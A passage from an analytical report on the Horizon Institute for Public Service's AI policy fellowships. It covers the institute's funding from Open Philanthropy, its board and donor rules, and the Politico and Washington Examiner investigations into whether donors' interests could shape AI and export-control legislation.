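Horizon has also begun recruiting people who need much less help to enter government. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people with relevant experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Most fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows start at $250,000. The regular fellowship now pays $130,000, up from $105,000 for the 2023 class.

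The new programme responds directly to the staff shortage and depends much less on training newcomers for long careers. It also runs the risk Zwetsloot worried about earlier, that high pay would attract people who would never accept a government salary. If these fellows leave when their funding ends, they may still have done valuable work, but Horizon would need to judge the programme by that work rather than by how many stayed.

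### Effects on policy

The fellows' work is difficult to judge in any of Horizon's programmes because host organisations supervise and direct them, and a single bill or agency decision usually involves many other people. Horizon publishes a list of fellows' accomplishments, which can show that they did substantial work but not what their offices would have done without them. According to Politico, the Commerce Committee's fellow mostly handled issues connected with the CHIPS and Science Act, parts of which deal with AI research. Even if someone could trace a provision to that fellow, they would still have to show that it made AI safer, and Muehlhauser himself is uncertain which policies help.

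## Horizon's board, its donor rules and the dispute over influence

Open Philanthropy had no formal control over Horizon, but all three of Horizon's first directors had worked for it or for organisations it funded. Critics argue that fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money should not work on AI law. They are right that fellows do such work and that Open Philanthropy has policy goals and ties to AI companies. But neither of the two main press investigations found that a donor had directed a fellow or that a fellow had written a provision to suit a donor.

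### The board

Horizon had three voting directors in 2022, according to the tax return that Civic Intelligence reproduces. Remco Zwetsloot, the president, and his co-founder Joan Gass, the treasurer, both worked full time. Helen Toner, the secretary, worked about an hour a week without pay. Horizon counted one director as independent, which must mean Toner, because a paid officer can't qualify.

Form 990 uses a narrow definition of "independent" that covers a director's pay from the charity and business dealings with it, so even a major donor can qualify. Toner was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET, and she sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023.

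The founders had been consultants to Open Philanthropy and came from the same professional network. Zwetsloot had worked at OpenAI and CSET, and The Org's page *Joan Gass* lists his co-founder as a former managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

Given that history, the directors probably didn't need instructions to share the funder's view of which technologies mattered. Horizon reported, though, that no one outside the board had formal power to appoint directors or veto the board's decisions.

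The board's internal checks were fairly limited. Each director signed a conflict-of-interest policy every year, and Horizon applied such policies when it chose fellows. An accountant compiled or reviewed the accounts, but Horizon had no audit and no audit committee. This mattered little while Horizon had barely started spending, but somewhat more the next year, when it was paying a full class of fellows. A board sub-committee reviewed executive pay, although Toner was the only director not on the payroll.

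Later changes to the board are hard to follow. The data site Lucidodata counts seven "reported officers" in the 2023 return, compared with three people in 2022. That count could include senior employees, so the board may not have had seven members. Cause IQ, which added Horizon personnel to its database in 2024, lists Michael Kratsios as a "Board Member" but doesn't specify whether he sat on the governing or advisory board.

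The difference matters because, if Kratsios had a vote at Horizon, the board had gained a prominent Republican and another link to the AI industry. In a questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed himself as a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, from 2021 to 2025. He also sat on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, from 2023 to 2025. AIP's *Michael Kratsios* dates his current post as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to March 2025.

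Horizon has kept working with the foundation whose board Kratsios sat on. Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a three-day event in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy, which the two organisations planned to co-host that August.

### The advisory board

Horizon also has an advisory board, and Jason Matheny sat on it "at one point", according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny founded CSET and runs the RAND Corporation. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He was not one of Horizon's three directors in 2022, so he had no vote on its governing board that year.

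His role still tied Horizon to RAND, which he ran. RAND hosts Horizon fellows and, like Horizon, receives money from Open Philanthropy. The Examiner doesn't report when he served on the advisory board or what advice he gave, and such a role can range from attending regular meetings to only lending a name.

A June 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs, a site that lists donors and grants, describes Horizon's advisers as experienced in government, national security, technology policy and public administration. It names Gass and Zwetsloot as co-executive directors, so the founders still run the organisation.

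### What Horizon accepts from donors

Horizon has a written fundraising policy under which it works independently of its donors. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to be supporting the fellowship to influence "specific policy outcomes". Horizon also says it takes no government or corporate funding, according to the fundsforNGOs profile.

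That policy excludes only donors who seek specific outcomes, such as the passage of a licensing bill. Open Philanthropy wanted more people in government who shared its concerns, which is a policy aim but not a specific outcome, so Horizon could accept its money without breaking the rule. The policy also relies on Horizon to judge a donor's motives, and Horizon has an obvious reason to judge generously when the donor supplies most of its budget.

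The ban on corporate money is clearer but has a similar limit. Horizon can still accept money from a person or foundation that owns shares in Anthropic, though not from Anthropic itself.

Horizon has supporters outside Open Philanthropy's circle. The Chronicle named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund as one but didn't give an amount. The fund doesn't appear under that name among the eleven donors that Grantable found in tax filings, which suggests that it gave through a donor-advised fund.

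### Politico's investigation

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* appeared on 13 October 2023, when Congress was considering its first broad AI laws. Bordelon used fellows' biographies on Horizon's website, Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the fellowship, and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI. He also interviewed AI researchers and ethics specialists and questioned the offices where fellows worked.

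Politico's main finding was where the fellows worked. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and all three had a Horizon fellow:

| Congressional host | Fellow's field | The office's response |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich, Democrat | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds, Republican | AI | None, despite several requests |
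| Senator Todd Young, Republican | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on his plan to license AI companies |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act |

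Fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The photographs showed at least two fellows, from the Heinrich and Rounds offices, at the Senate forum of technology executives, researchers and senators.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon could at least have answered for 2022, since Gass had signed that year's tax return a month before the article appeared. Both gifts Horizon received that year came from organizations linked to Open Philanthropy.

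Part of the Politico article concerns RAND rather than Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND said the document was not final. This is the article's most concrete evidence of someone in the wider network promoting a particular law, but the article doesn't connect any Horizon fellow with the proposal.

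### The conflict-of-interest argument

The critics' case can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Open Philanthropy's money pays the fellows.
2. Open Philanthropy and its donors have policy goals and ties to AI companies.
3. The fellows work on AI law.
4. Therefore the donors' interests may enter legislation.

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the indirect funding. He thought it suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism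 or AI companies, and wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

Skaggs's remedy could leave the fellowship much as it is, with better labels, while Stretton's would stop an AI specialist paid through Horizon from advising Congress on AI, which is the purpose of the placement.

#### The money

The first premise, about the source of Horizon's money, was substantially true when Politico published its article, since Open Philanthropy had paid for Horizon's launch and its first class. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon now operated independently, but that concerns who controls the money more than where it came from. The premise has weakened since, because gifts traceable to Open Philanthropy had fallen below half of Horizon's total contributions by the end of 2024, though the true share could be higher.

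Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed to the older TechCongress and AAAS programmes, which show that privately funded congressional fellows predate Horizon. But these examples are not entirely independent of Horizon. According to Cause IQ, Horizon's 2023 grants included $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, as well as $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists.

The grants to TechCongress and the Federation of American Scientists were for fellowships. Horizon may have used those groups to place or pay some of its own fellows. If so, a donor's money could pass through two nonprofits before it reached a fellow in a government office, which would make Skaggs's request for disclosure harder to meet.

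#### The donors' goals and interests

Open Philanthropy has written at length about its policy goals. It is less clear whether its donors could profit from AI rules.

Politico reported many connections between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw the fellowship at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who was its director of AI strategy at the time of the report, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016.

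Levine said the OpenAI grant supported safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did have one, and promised that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". If he keeps that promise, he won't get richer from a law that helps Anthropic, but his philanthropy will have more to spend. The pledge therefore makes his interest philanthropic instead of private, but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't cover anyone else's holdings.

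Politico missed a more direct link between Horizon and an AI company than the one through Asana's investors. Toner sat on the boards of both Horizon and OpenAI in 2022, though this doesn't show that she influenced a fellowship placement.

The commercial argument also depends on a law that would help these companies. Politico's example was licensing, which Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed for advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the largest. Levine argued that rules limited to the most powerful models would burden rich companies but not smaller ones.

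The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Licensing is therefore a poor example of a policy that Open Philanthropy's associates in industry all wanted. Stretton's objection could hold even without the profit motive, since he was also concerned about a funder's policy interests. But his claim that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" does not describe the programme well, because Horizon is a nonprofit and only some of its fellows came from AI companies. Blumenthal's fellow was one of these, having come straight from OpenAI.

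Zwetsloot doubted that such a background makes someone loyal to the industry. He told the Chronicle that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical because of what they saw there.

#### The fellows' work

The third premise has the strongest evidence. In its first call for applications, Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among the activities of congressional fellows. Most of the offices in Politico's table confirmed that their fellows worked on AI or related policy.

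Horizon's main reply is that it doesn't choose that work. Fellows and host organisations choose each other, and then the host sets the tasks. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and gives none to fellows. Some of the work he cited had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa.

This answers a charge that Horizon runs its fellows as lobbyists, but not Stretton's objection, which was to the subject of the work even if a senator's own staff assigned it. Supervision is also a weaker safeguard than usual here, because offices take on fellows for technical knowledge that their permanent staff lack. A senior aide can decide whether to support a bill without being able to tell which technical claims about it are disputed.

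#### How a donor's interests could reach a bill

Neither investigation found an instruction from a donor to a fellow, which would be the simplest way to exert influence. Influence through the choice of fellows is more plausible, because a funder that picks people who already share its concerns doesn't need to tell them what to write.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy deny screening for beliefs about long-term AI risk, but the original programme gave weight to whether applicants shared Open Philanthropy's priorities. When prospective applicants asked in 2021 how it differed from TechCongress and AAAS, Open Philanthropy staff replied in forum comments that they were "particularly excited" about fellows who shared the organisation's focus on long-term implications. This weakens the comparison with those programmes, because Open Philanthropy named selection as a difference.

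People who share priorities can still disagree about a bill. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. The source's evidence came from socialising with fellows, so it is closer to an informed impression than a survey.

A fellowship can also change what an office pays attention to. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico follow-up, quotes an anonymous AI and biosecurity researcher who said constant repetition was pushing policymakers to focus on existential risk. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared the same thing and thought Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI law. Fellows could have this influence even if they all acted honestly, and it is almost impossible to separate from the effects of think tanks,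 company executives and news about AI itself.

A conflict of interest is a reason to worry about someone's judgement even before anything goes wrong, so it is reasonable to conclude that donors' interests *may* enter legislation. The stronger claim, that Open Philanthropy used Horizon to shape a law, needs evidence about a particular law, which Politico did not offer.

### The law on outside pay

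Politico and the Washington Examiner write that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies and in Congress. This is correct for agencies but appears wrong for congressional offices.

The act allows temporary exchanges between federal agencies and outside bodies, including certain nonprofits. Its definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch, the courts and some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It doesn't list the House, the Senate or their members' offices. Congress instead allows privately paid fellows under its own rules, and the three systems treat a sponsor's interests differently:

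| Place of work | Main rule | What it means for a donor's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | An assigned worker must follow federal conflict-of-interest law | The worker must stay out of matters that affect their own finances or their employer's; the law does not automatically extend this to the employer's donors |
| Senate | A full-time worker who stays more than 90 days must agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and the supervisor must report who pays an outside-funded worker | The report identifies the source of the pay, which could be Horizon without naming Horizon's donors |
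| House | Ethics guidance tells offices not to give an outside-paid fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge | Closest to Stretton's standard, but the sponsor is Horizon, which says it has no policy positions to advance |

These rules mostly concern whoever pays the fellow directly, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are at least one step further removed. A fellow could therefore follow every rule while working on a bill that a major donor to Horizon strongly supports. Skaggs and Stretton criticised a gap in the rules more than a breach of them, and neither accused a named fellow of breaking the law.

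### The Washington Examiner on export controls

The Washington Examiner returned to the subject on 6 November 2025, according to *effective altruism*, its list of stories on the movement. By then the policy at issue was export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support them because they worry about China's military use of AI and its weak research safeguards.

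The article's best evidence comes from Horizon's own profiles of two fellows who worked on export controls, a policy that many people in the funder's movement favoured. One worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where her duties included "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

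The Examiner then turned to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Banks's office had also written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia and China while the fellow was there.

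The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The office did not respond, which is not evidence either way. The article acknowledges that security hawks also support export controls, so a Republican senator had ample reason to introduce such a bill without Horizon's help. Showing that the fellow influenced the bill would require drafts, emails or an account from someone in the office, and the article has none of these.

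The Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence that Horizon doesn't serve just one party, and it fits Horizon's statement that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum". It is much weaker evidence about the donors' influence, because a funder with a goal that both parties might support would want fellows in both.

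The article also gives no date for Stretton's remark about the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress." He made it to Politico in 2023, when the argument was about licensing and new AI regulation. Readers could easily mistake it for a comment on Banks or export controls.

The Examiner's list had no later story about Horizon as of 18 May 2026, and a limited search found no congressional inquiry into the fellowship that year.
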